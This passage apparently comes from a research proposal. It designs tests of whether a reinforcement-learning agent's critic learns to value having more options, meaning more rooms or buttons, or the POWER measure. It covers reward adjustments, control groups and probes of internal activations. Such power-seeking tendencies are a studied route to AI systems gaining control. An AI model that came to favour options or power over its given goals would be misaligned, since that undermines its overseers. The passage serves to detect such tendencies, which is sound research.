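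A critic in any group that uses the labels correctly gives the same output in all the test antechambers. A critic that has learned to use the number of rooms as a shortcut gives a higher output for 32 rooms in the uniform group, the same output in the control group and a lower one in the reversed group. If training produces a general measure of options regardless of the rewards, the output for 32 rooms should be higher in all three groups.

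A real policy sometimes presses the wrong button, and may do so more often when there are 32 buttons, so the researchers should measure each agent's return in each antechamber and adjust the rewards until the returns match. They should also use an algorithm that leaves entropy out of the critic's target, because an entropy bonus would make the critic's correct output depend on the number of buttons.

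The test could also use goals that change between episodes and that the agent learns only after entering an antechamber. With uniform rewards, the correct outputs then match the POWER row of the table, and multiplying the rewards of the 32 rooms by 0.825 makes the returns equal. A critic that had learned power-averaged value over these training goals would also give equal outputs, because power-averaged value equals expected return for those goals. Any remaining preference for the 32 rooms would have to come from something other than the training goals.

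The critic's earlier layers might contain the number of rooms even if its output shows no effect of options. Researchers could test for this by training a probe to predict the number from the critic's internal activity. The probe should do better than one trained on the raw input, since the input already shows the buttons and their labels. McGrath and colleagues also used this control. To find out whether the critic uses the number, the researchers could alter the internal activity that carries it and see whether the predicted return changes.
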